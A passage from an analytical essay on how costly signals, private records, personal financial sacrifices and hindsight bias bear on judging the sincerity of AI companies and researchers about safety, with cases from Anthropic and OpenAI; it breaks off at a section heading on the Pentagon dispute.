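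The numbers that Hoffman and colleagues used in their simulations show how this works. Half the receivers are strongly selective, a receiver notices a buried signal one time in three, and the signal costs 1. A high sender gains 12 from a strongly selective partner and 3 from a weakly selective one, while a medium sender gains 4 from either. The expected payoffs, after subtracting the cost of the signal, are:

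| Sender | Clear signal | Buried signal |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Medium | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Each type of sender does better with a different choice, so whether a sender buries its signal reveals its type. In the simulations, senders and receivers began with no signals and no partnerships, gradually copied the most successful strategies, and settled into the same pattern.

With these payoffs, hiding a deed separates the two types only if the chance of discovery is between 20 and 50 percent. Below 20 percent, high senders would rather announce their deeds, and above 50 percent, medium senders would start hiding theirs too. A company that quietly takes a safety measure in an industry full of leaks may just expect the news to get out.

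Nobody in the game cares about the good deed itself. Every sender wants partners, and high senders bury their signals because they would rather win the approval of a demanding audience than a large one. For an AI company, the demanding audience might be a few hundred safety researchers, and the larger one its ordinary customers. An insincere company that badly needed those researchers would have the same reason to hide its sacrifices. If medium senders in the example gained 12 instead of 4 from a strongly selective partner, and strongly selective receivers still accepted buried signals, burying would bring medium senders 1.7 and a clear signal only 1.0. A hidden sacrifice can therefore show whose approval a company wants, but not that the company would have acted without any approval.

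Quillien (2019), in *Universal modesty in signal-burying games*, showed that the game has another equilibrium, in which every sender who signals hides the signal. Hiding then no longer separates high from medium senders, but discovering a hidden signal is still some evidence that the sender is high if high senders' signals are easier to notice. In one of Quillien's simulations, 30 percent of senders were high and 40 percent medium, and receivers noticed buried signals 80 percent of the time from high senders and 40 percent of the time from medium ones. With these figures, when everyone who can signal buries the signal, high senders make up 43 percent of those signaling but 60 percent of those discovered.

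### Claude in 2022

Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude is the best-known case of an AI company giving up something the public didn't yet know it had. Most of what the public knows about the decision comes from Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, dated March 8, 2023. The company wrote that it trained an initial version in spring 2022 and chose to "prioritize using it for safety research" rather than release it to the public. It said it had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available AI had narrowed. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in the meantime, on November 30, 2022.

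The account appeared nearly a year after the training and six days before Anthropic opened Claude to business customers on March 14. The timing doesn't make the account false, but Anthropic disclosed the sacrifice itself and stood to gain from doing so.

Anthropic's staff knew about Claude in 2022, and the decision to hold it back may have appealed to other insiders too. Some critics say the company's leaders gave early investors and employees the impression that it would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. If so, holding Claude back also met the expectations of people whose money and work the company needed. Commentators have speculated that word of Claude reached OpenAI and encouraged it to build ChatGPT.

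*Decoding Intentions*, CSET's October 2023 report on costly signals, interpreted the delay favorably. According to the report, Anthropic waited until another company had released a similarly capable product, and gave up possible revenue, to show that it would avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to set off. CSET classified the lost revenue as an installment cost, one of the report's four kinds of costly signal, and said the company could not offset it over time. It wrote that Anthropic's aim was to promote industry norms, not to recover its losses "by gaining a wider market share". Helen Toner, a co-author, sat on OpenAI's board at the time and had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor.

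The dates support part of this reading. Anthropic had a working model at least five months before ChatGPT appeared, and an earlier release could have brought it publicity and investment. *Core Views* also presents the delay as part of a wider policy. Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish research that makes AI more capable, to avoid speeding up progress, and that it tried to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. But a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets would also have kept this research private.

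CSET's claim about motive is harder to support, because several other explanations fit the same facts. A model that researchers can use may still be too unreliable or too easy to misuse to release as a product, and a young company may have nobody to handle customers. Computing power could also have been scarce, since a company needs chips both to serve the public and to run experiments. Anthropic's word "prioritize" is compatible with this, because it implies a choice between competing uses. These explanations are unproven, but an insincere company facing either problem would also have waited.

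The timing of Claude's release does not establish Anthropic's motive. If Anthropic was waiting for others to catch up, we would expect it to release Claude after ChatGPT. But an insincere company that had just seen ChatGPT prove the demand for chatbots, or one that needed until early 2023 to finish its product, would have released its own at about the same time.

It is also unclear how large the sacrifice looked in 2022. CSET describes ChatGPT as a "research preview" that OpenAI intended to be relatively inconspicuous. If OpenAI did not foresee the enormous demand, Anthropic may not have either, so it may have expected to lose much less by waiting than it now appears to have lost. Once the demand was obvious, Anthropic opened Claude to customers in less than four months.

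Internal documents from 2022 could help decide between these explanations. Evidence that Claude was ready, that Anthropic had the capacity to serve customers, and that its leaders expected substantial revenue would support CSET's reading. A list of unresolved product faults, or a plan to use every available chip for research because Anthropic had no more, would weaken it. Without such records, an observer might estimate that a sincere company would have waited with probability 0.8 and an insincere one with probability 0.5. That gives a likelihood ratio of 1.6, which would raise a 50 percent probability of sincerity to about 62 percent.

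### Private records from the OpenAI lawsuit

Private messages and diaries can provide better evidence of motive than a company's later account of itself, because their writers were not addressing the public. They can count against a company as easily as for it. Some of the most revealing records about an AI company became public through a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later left, sued the company in 2024, arguing that its leaders had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had helped fund.

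OpenAI responded in March 2024 by publishing some of its old emails with Musk. In one from January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, then its research director, told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment for the time being. Musk agreed.

OpenAI's early openness looked like a sacrifice because it gave away research that a business might have kept. Sutskever's email shows that at least one of its leaders saw a private benefit at the time, which was that openness helped with recruitment. It does not show that recruitment was the only motive, and Sutskever also argued that sharing the science of advanced AI could one day be dangerous. OpenAI released the email to show that Musk had accepted its plans, and it revealed the recruitment benefit only incidentally. This makes the evidence more credible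 than a favorable detail the company chose to advertise.

The lawsuit also made public parts of a private diary kept by Greg Brockman, another co-founder and now OpenAI's president. In entries from late 2017, Brockman worried that it would be dishonest to say they were committed to the nonprofit and then switch to a for-profit structure a few months later. The entries suggest that OpenAI's leaders were considering a change they were reluctant to admit to Musk, and show that Brockman was uneasy about misleading him. OpenAI replied that Musk's side had quoted the diary selectively, and that Musk had himself wanted a for-profit company under his control.

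A diary has almost no audience, so it is good evidence of what its author was thinking that day. It is weaker evidence of what a whole company wanted. Opposing lawyers also search such records for the most damaging lines. A court's ruling on Musk's claims would not settle how sincere OpenAI's leaders were, because legal claims depend on matters such as what they promised him and whether he sued in time.

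### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

In October 2026 a leak made it possible to compare what Anthropic told the public about regulation with what it gave lawmakers in confidence. In June the company had published a policy framework that went beyond its earlier support for transparency rules. According to a summary by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), the framework called for mandatory testing for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, large-scale discovery of cyber vulnerabilities, loss of control over autonomous systems, and automated AI research that could accelerate the others. The framework would let the government block models that failed.

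On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft also called for outside testing and for blocking dangerous models, but with much tighter limits on the government. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for the order, and no other agency could suspend a model. AI companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

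Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two House members introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that Anthropic's draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Under the draft, the court would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

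The draft would also have overridden several state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, and barred states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim concludes that the draft arguably made a dangerous model even harder to stop, but he credits it with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

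Anthropic's explanations changed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson first defended the draft, telling Politico that it represented the public framework's proposals and that "these are sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After several days of criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. In December, chief executive Dario Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that the team had gone beyond its intended task, and that he had not read the document, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

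If Amodei's account is right, the draft is better evidence about Anthropic's policy staff than about its chief executive. But his account doesn't fit easily with the spokesperson's defense, which presented the draft as company policy. The confidentiality is less suspicious because companies often share draft bills privately, and the provisions would have become public if a member of Congress had introduced them. Anthropic could have hoped to hide only that it wrote the bill.

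The terms of the draft are more informative than its secrecy. An insincere company would have an obvious reason to make its models hard to block and to replace several state laws with one mild federal law. Even a sincere company might want a judge to protect it from a hostile administration, particularly after the Pentagon dispute. Hashim attributes the draft to a company trying to protect itself from a "capricious executive branch". That concern could explain the role of the courts, but it doesn't explain well why the draft lets evaluators certify themselves or stops states from acting. On balance, the draft should somewhat lower an observer's confidence in Anthropic's sincerity.

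Amodei defended Anthropic's wider record in a public reply to Calvin, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He conceded that the company could have handled the draft better, but listed safety measures from the past year that he said had cost it a great deal commercially. They included strict biological safeguards, support for export controls and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Most of these measures were public and had already earned the company some credit.

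Amodei wrote that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one California passed. If the company did this privately, at a time when he says supporting regulation was politically dangerous for it, it would be evidence pointing the opposite way from the leaked draft. Outsiders could not easily see this conduct, so for now the claim rests on the word of Amodei, whom it favors, but legislators and their staff took part in the negotiations and could confirm or deny it. Any revised version of the federal bill will be weaker evidence of motive than the leaked one, because Anthropic will have written it knowing that its critics would read it.

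## Do costs that fall on the decision-makers show more?

Amodei says Anthropic's safety measures cost the company a great deal, but most of that cost fell on shareholders other than the founders. The seven founders together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic, so if a safety measure costs the company $1 billion, the average founder's shares lose about $14 million in value, and the other shareholders lose about $900 million.

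A founder with $14 billion in shares would barely notice losing $14 million on a safety measure. An insincere founder would approve it if the resulting praise or influence seemed worth more than that. The company could then lose money on the measure, even with the customers and recruits it attracted, while the leaders who chose it benefited. The simple rule for safety sacrifices treats a company as one actor with one cost and one benefit, but to judge what its leaders want, an observer has to estimate the leaders' own costs and benefits.

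Most of the cost of Anthropic's corporate giving also fell on shareholders other than the founders. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes the large non-cash expense that the company reported for its giving. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*, reports that the company put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the total, into a Public Benefit Fund. At the price in the last private funding round, those shares were worth about $50 billion. The founders bore only about $5 billion of that, through the reduced value of their own shares.

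Very large corporate losses can fall on the decision-makers personally. A pause in development that halved Anthropic's value would have cost an average founder about $10 billion at the price of the November share offering. Leaders can also lose their jobs if they anger investors or directors. But most of the sacrifices that AI companies point to are far too small to have either effect.

When leaders give up their own money, this gap between the company's loss and theirs disappears. The size of the gift is still a poor measure of the sacrifice, because the sacrifice depends on how much the giver has left and whether they wanted the money.

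### The founders' pledge

Each of Anthropic's founders has promised to give 80 percent of their shares in the company to charity. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the pledge using the share counts in the prospectus and the last private price. The founders hold almost identical stakes of about 240 million shares each, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. The table repeats the calculation at the offering price of $83 a share.

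| | Last private price (about $59) | Offering price ($83) |
|---|---|---|
| All seven founders' shares | $99.3 billion | $140 billion |
| Amount pledged (80%) | $79.4 billion | $112 billion |
| Average founder's shares | $14.2 billion | $20.0 billion |
| Average founder's remaining shares after the pledge | $2.8 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Smallest stake that keeps a founder's say in the controlling vote | $0.28 billion | $0.40 billion |

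An average founder who kept the promise would therefore still have about $2.8 billion, enough to buy almost anything for personal use that $14 billion could buy. The gift also costs the founder less than its market value, because American donors generally avoid capital gains tax on shares they give to charity.

The founders are not yet bound to give anything. The prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions", as Faisal reports, and leaves the timing and the recipients open. An insincere founder could make such a pledge, gain the goodwill, and put off giving for decades. The pledge is still some evidence of sincerity, because openly breaking it would be embarrassing, but irrevocably transferring the shares would be much stronger evidence. The seven pledges also aren't independent pieces of evidence, because a founder who refused to join the other six would have looked greedy.

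The founders could also keep considerable influence over the money. Sataua notes that they may give through private foundations or donor-advised funds, which are accounts from which donors recommend grants. Someone who directs an $11 billion foundation has access to politicians, universities and the press. A founder who cared more about influence than possessions might prefer the foundation to the shares.

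The pledge takes no power away from Anthropic's founders, because control of the company does not depend on owning most of its shares. Under the prospectus, a company belonging to the founders holds a special share that gives them 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters that go to shareholders. A founder who keeps at least 2 percent of the shares he or she owned at the offering keeps a say in how that company votes, and so could give away the other 98 percent without losing that say. The founders' control is limited by a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint a majority of the board.

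If the founders give the shares away, they will show that they don't much want wealth beyond the first few billion dollars. That would rule out one explanation of their conduct, that they talk about safety to become as rich as possible. In the blood donor experiment that Bénabou and Tirole cite, letting women pass their fee to a charity restored their willingness to give blood. The founders' case is less clear-cut because they would keep 20 percent of an enormous fortune, whereas the donors could give away the whole fee.

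Indifference to wealth is also different from willingness to slow down. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei presented the pledge as a response to inequality and warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". People can be generous with their money and still careless about the risks of AI. They can also race for generous reasons, since a founder who believes that $11 billion will save many lives has a moral reason to want the shares to rise. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the value of Anthropic's giving depends on its share price. The charities that expect the money have the same interest in the company's growth as its investors.

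On the other hand, giving the shares away would reduce what the founders lose by slowing down. If a measure cost Anthropic $1 billion, an average founder who had given away 80 percent of their shares would lose about $3 million instead of $14 million. Whether this makes the founders more cautious depends on how much they care about the other $11 million, which the charities would lose. Later corporate sacrifices would also be weaker evidence of what the founders are willing to lose, since less of their own money would be at stake.

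### Altman's lack of equity

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that he owns no shares in the company, and according to *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026), he had no equity and a salary of $76,000 as of February 2026. This goes further than the Anthropic pledge in one way, because the Anthropic founders can still change their minds about shares they own, while Altman had none to keep.

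Whether this counts as a sacrifice depends on what Altman turned down. If OpenAI's board offered him a specific stake and he refused it, his loss would be real and possibly larger than any Anthropic founder's. If he never had such an offer, the cost is hard to estimate. Altman was already rich from earlier investments, so he could do without a large salary more easily than most of his employees. OpenAI could also grant him shares later, which makes his position about as reversible as the founders' pledge.

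Running OpenAI brings rewards besides money, including fame and access to heads of government. An executive who mainly wanted those would accept the job without shares almost as readily as one who mainly wanted AI to be safe. Altman's lack of equity is therefore some evidence that he isn't running OpenAI for the money, but very little evidence of how much he would give up for safety.

Altman has no OpenAI shares that fall in value when the company delays a product, so he has one less reason to hurry. But this also means that a delay that costs OpenAI billions isn't evidence that he would accept a financial loss himself. He could still lose his job, as he did for a few days in November 2023, when the board fired him over concerns about his candor.

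### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Some employees have risked their own money to leave a company or criticize it. Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and worked on forecasts of AI progress. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". In its exit papers, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned.

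Kokotajlo refused to sign and was prepared to lose all his vested equity. It was worth roughly $1.7 million, according to a New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted in June 2024, or about $2 million, according to TIME. He estimated that it made up at least 85 percent of his family's wealth, so losing it would have left them with about $300,000 at the lower valuation. The Anthropic founders have pledged nearly the same share of their stakes, but each would keep more than nine thousand times what his family would have had left.

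Even so, Kokotajlo said in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that two years at OpenAI had left him with plenty of money and that losing the equity made basically no difference to his family's well-being. He also expected AI to transform the world by about the end of the decade, which made extra savings seem less important.

That expectation makes his sacrifice smaller but better evidence that he believed his own warnings. Someone who predicted an upheaval only for effect would have valued the $1.7 million in full. Kokotajlo also told Patel that one powerful argument for signing was that OpenAI would never dare to sue, so he could keep the money and criticize the company anyway. Someone who mainly wanted a career as a critic would have found that argument attractive.

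Kokotajlo's choice was fairly private when he made it. His wife, some friends and OpenAI knew, and he had taken legal advice, but the agreements had not yet become a national story. He recalled expecting "a little news story at some point" and some praise from people who worked on AI safety, and being afraid of breaking the law and being sued. He gave this account a year later, after everything had turned out well, but it fits what he wrote online around the time he left. He said then that media attention scared him a bit and that he wasn't sure what he wanted to say.

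In May 2024 Vox reported on the agreements, and many OpenAI employees joined the public criticism. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that former employees received a message on May 23 saying that OpenAI "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity. His refusal is still good evidence of his motives, because he expected to lose the money when he refused.

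Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, may have given up more in the end. Kokotajlo told Patel that Aschenbrenner had been at the company for less than a year and had no vested equity, but that OpenAI offered to let him keep some if he signed. Aschenbrenner declined. Kokotajlo believed Aschenbrenner never received the equity, though neither he nor Patel was certain.

Kokotajlo's decision also brought him benefits. TIME profiled him, and he founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. About a million people visited its scenario *AI 2027* in the first few weeks, according to the careers organization 80,000 Hours. His refusal probably helped him find that audience, since it gave people a reason to trust him. But he says he expected much less, and he could have become a forecaster without risking most of his wealth.

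Very few people refused to sign, as Kokotajlo did, but signing is weak evidence that someone didn't care deeply about speaking freely. Kokotajlo knew former colleagues who had signed on their last day without reading all the papers, and others may have assumed that such terms were normal. Suppose that one in ten employees who cared deeply about speaking freely would have refused to sign, compared with one in 200 of the rest. A refusal would then be 20 times as likely from someone in the first group, and would raise an observer's confidence that the person belonged to that group from 50 to 95 percent. A signature would lower it only to about 47 percent.

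### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, about ten weeks before its shares began trading. He warned on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and that employees had to stay for six before any of their stock vested. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) puts his time at the lab at three years in its headline, but Coxon came from OpenAI, so that figure probably includes his time there.

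Coxon therefore gave up shares he had not yet earned, unlike Kokotajlo, who risked shares he already had. Almost anyone who leaves a technology company, even for a better-paid job, forfeits some unvested stock. Coxon has not said how much his grant was worth, and he still has equity in OpenAI, so the fraction of his wealth he gave up is unknown.

The timing is more informative. Suppose, for illustration, that his grant was worth $4 million and vested evenly over four years. Two more months of work would have secured $500,000. Waiting might not have reduced his publicity much, because he would have reached the six-month mark in early November, just before the offering made Anthropic front-page news. Someone who only wanted attention could have waited and had the money as well. According to Mills, other AI researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of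 work and presumably after their stock had vested.

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days, and in November he spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). He had more reason than Kokotajlo to expect an audience, since by 2026 several departing researchers had become well known for their warnings. He couldn't have counted on that many views, but even a much smaller response might have helped someone who wanted a public career.

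Coxon argued that leaving early made him more credible, because he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This answers the common suspicion that AI companies issue warnings to advertise how powerful their products are. His OpenAI shares weaken the argument slightly, since damage to Anthropic could help its main rival. But a warning that the whole industry might kill everyone is unlikely to raise OpenAI's value.

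### From the employee to the company

The people who resigned were not acting for the companies they left, so their sacrifices are evidence of their own motives. Those sacrifices can still affect what an observer should think of the companies, because someone who gave something up to speak is more likely to believe what they say. They may still be mistaken or have seen only part of what happened.

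Kokotajlo's testimony counts against OpenAI. He said that in 2023 he urged Altman to "pivot to safety" and spend more on guarding against AI's risks, and that Altman claimed to agree but little changed. His willingness to lose $1.7 million makes it unlikely that he invented the conversation. Altman may still have had good reasons for moving slowly, or made changes that Kokotajlo, as a governance researcher, would not have seen.

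Coxon's testimony about Anthropic is more mixed than the headlines suggested. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has "to cut corners". He also thought that people in the industry sometimes used excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China to justify pushing ahead. If he is right that they sincerely believe AI could be catastrophic, the company's warnings are probably more than marketing. But people can believe in a danger and still be unwilling to give anything up to reduce it. Coxon had also spent only four months at the company, which had more than 5,000 employees.

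OpenAI's exit papers are more direct evidence about a company, because OpenAI wrote them. Kokotajlo acknowledged to Patel that agreements not to criticize a former employer are fairly common in the technology industry. But companies usually offer extra money in return, whereas OpenAI threatened to take away pay people had already earned. A company that wanted outsiders to hear about its safety problems would have had little reason to impose such terms. Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" not to have known about them, so they may reveal less about him than about the people who drafted and approved them. OpenAI's decision to drop the terms is weaker evidence in its favor, since by then its own employees were objecting and keeping the terms would have hurt the company more than dropping them.

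## Does it matter whether the benefits could be foreseen?

Kokotajlo's refusal is good evidence of his motives even though he kept his equity, because motives depend on what people expect when they decide. Likewise, a company that shelves a risky product has made a real sacrifice even if the decision unexpectedly attracts customers and leaves it richer. But if a company spends $50 million on safety testing purely to win a contract, and the contract goes to a rival, the loss is the result of a bad investment and no evidence that the company cared about safety.

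The expected benefit, B in the simple rule, depends on both the size of the benefit and its probability. Suppose a measure costs 100 and has a one in four chance of bringing in 300. The expected benefit is 75, so an insincere company declines, while a sincere company that values the safety gain at 80 goes ahead. The measure is equally good evidence of sincerity whether or not the 300 arrives, although critics may call it a shrewd business move if the company ends up 200 better off, and admirers may call it selfless if the company ends up 100 worse off.

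Results are some evidence of what a company expected, since large benefits occur more often when there was good reason to expect them. But people who know how a decision turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was.

### Hindsight bias

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this tendency in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes three experiments. In the first, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They then estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. Some students read only the description. For the others, Fischhoff added a sentence that presented one of the outcomes, chosen at random, as the true one. The table gives the average estimates for the war, from groups of 20 students.

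| Outcome | Students who read no outcome | Students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment, using four different events. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points, and learning the outcome roughly doubled the odds that students gave it. Learning the outcome also changed which facts they thought were important. In one version, students who read that the British won gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution after early defeats than did students who read that the Gurkas won.

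The other two experiments tested whether people can ignore an outcome they already know. Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher on average than those of students who had not been told. He then asked 94 students to guess how other students, who did not know the outcome, had answered. Those among the 94 who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who did not. Their task was much like that of an observer in 2026 trying to work out what a company's leaders foresaw in 2021.

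The leaders' own memories can mislead them too. In a related study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. When the same people later tried to recall their predictions, they overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had occurred.

In the earlier example, doubling the odds would turn a 25 percent chance of a benefit into a 40 percent chance. The expected benefit would then appear to be 120 instead of 75, and so would exceed the measure's cost of 100. An observer would wrongly conclude that an insincere company would also have taken the measure.

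Attempts to reproduce the original experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. But *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a modest average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. Observers should therefore expect some bias, but not assume that it always doubles the odds.

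Hindsight can also make a company look better than it should. If a government punishes a company for refusing a request, people may decide that the punishment was inevitable, and so overestimate the loss the company knowingly accepted.

### How to date an expectation

Evidence from the time of a decision can reduce these errors. The most direct evidence is emails, board papers and sales forecasts written before the outcome was known. Investors' terms show what they thought a company was worth, although a low price can reflect high risk as well as low expectations. Rivals' behavior also helps, because a safety measure that looked profitable should have attracted insincere companies too. If none of them adopted it, either they expected it to lose money or they had less to gain from it.

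An earlier case with the same benefit can show that the benefit was foreseeable. A company that has seen a competitor win customers by refusing a contract can hope for the same result. If no company had gained this way before, observers need another reason to think the leaders expected the benefit.

### OpenAI's nonprofit founding

When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, it said it wanted to work without needing to generate a financial return. As a nonprofit it could have no shareholders, so its founders gave up the chance to own part of it. They could see that a stake might be valuable, because Google had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind the previous year, reportedly for more than $400 million.

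Emails made public during Musk's dispute with OpenAI show that the founders considered other structures before choosing a nonprofit. In May 2015, Altman suggested to Musk that a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world while the people working on it received "startup-like compensation" if it succeeded. That November, Musk proposed an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit. The founders therefore did not choose a nonprofit simply because it was the custom for research laboratories.

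OpenAI's founders could foresee some benefits of the nonprofit structure. They had to recruit researchers whom Google and Facebook could pay far more, and a public-spirited legal structure would have appealed to those researchers, as would the openness that Sutskever valued. Altman gave another motive in his May email, which was to have someone other than Google develop advanced AI first. An ambitious founder might want that for the influence it would bring.

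The cost also varied between founders. Altman and Musk were already rich. Sutskever said he had turned down offers worth several times what OpenAI paid him, although it still paid him about $1.9 million in 2016.

Nobody in 2015 had good reason to expect ChatGPT's commercial success. Google researchers did not publish the transformer, the design modern language models depend on, until 2017. OpenAI's later profits are therefore weak evidence that its founders planned to become rich through a nonprofit.

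OpenAI's change of structure is harder to interpret. By late 2017, according to Brockman's diary, its leaders were considering a for-profit company, and in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns. A plan from 2017 is weak evidence of what the leaders intended in 2015, though hindsight can easily make the nonprofit look like a temporary disguise. Between those years, they had concluded that they needed far more money for computing power than donors would give. A message from before the founding that proposed using the nonprofit to attract talent and converting it later would be much stronger evidence.

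OpenAI's founding as a nonprofit is therefore fairly good evidence that its founders were not mainly seeking profit in 2015. It is weaker evidence that they would have given up influence for safety, since they expected the nonprofit to make them leaders in the field.

### The founding of Anthropic

Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026, which makes it hard to think of its founding as a sacrifice. Several former employees told Nolan that the seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some said personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei also played a role.

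The founders gave up good positions at the laboratory that had just built GPT-3, then the best-known large language model, and risked their new company failing. But founders usually own a much larger share of a company than employees do, and people with no particular concern about safety were also leaving jobs to start AI companies. Former Google researchers helped start the language model company Cohere in 2019, and others left Google in 2021 to start the chatbot company Character.AI.

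Several of Anthropic's founders also had unusually good reasons to expect AI to become valuable. In 2020 they helped publish research showing that language models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power. They couldn't have known that an average founder's stake would be worth $14 billion or more, but even a 1 percent chance of that has an expected value of at least $140 million. Their decision to leave OpenAI and start a company is therefore weak evidence of sincerity.

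The kind of company Anthropic's founders started is better evidence of their motives than their departure from OpenAI. A quarrel with Altman could explain why they left, but not why they made safety their stated purpose. In 2021 few businesses were buying access to language models. OpenAI had begun selling it only the year before, and Anthropic did not open Claude to business customers until 2023. The founders might have guessed that companies would one day pay more for a safe supplier, but they had little evidence of it.

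They had better reason to expect that a focus on safety would attract money and staff. In 2017, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, largely because of concern about AI's risks. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan. Many also belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good.

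Anthropic's first investors came from the same circles. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risks, led a $124 million investment in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX later bought about $500 million of non-voting shares. Tallinn has since written that the founders could have raised as much from venture capitalists, perhaps at a better valuation. He thinks they did not want investors' desire for profit to heavily influence the company's early strategy.

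If Tallinn is right, the founders may have chosen their investors at the expense of selling more of their company than they had to. But he was replying to critics of his investments in AI, so he had a reason to believe that Anthropic would have found the money without him. He also thought it plausible that investors known for their concern about safety had helped with recruitment. And sympathetic investors leave founders with more control, which an insincere founder would want too.

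### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon left a much fuller record from the time of the decision. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and attack targets by itself.

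In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

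Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Congress had created the designation to protect military systems against sabotage and spying.

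#### What each side argued

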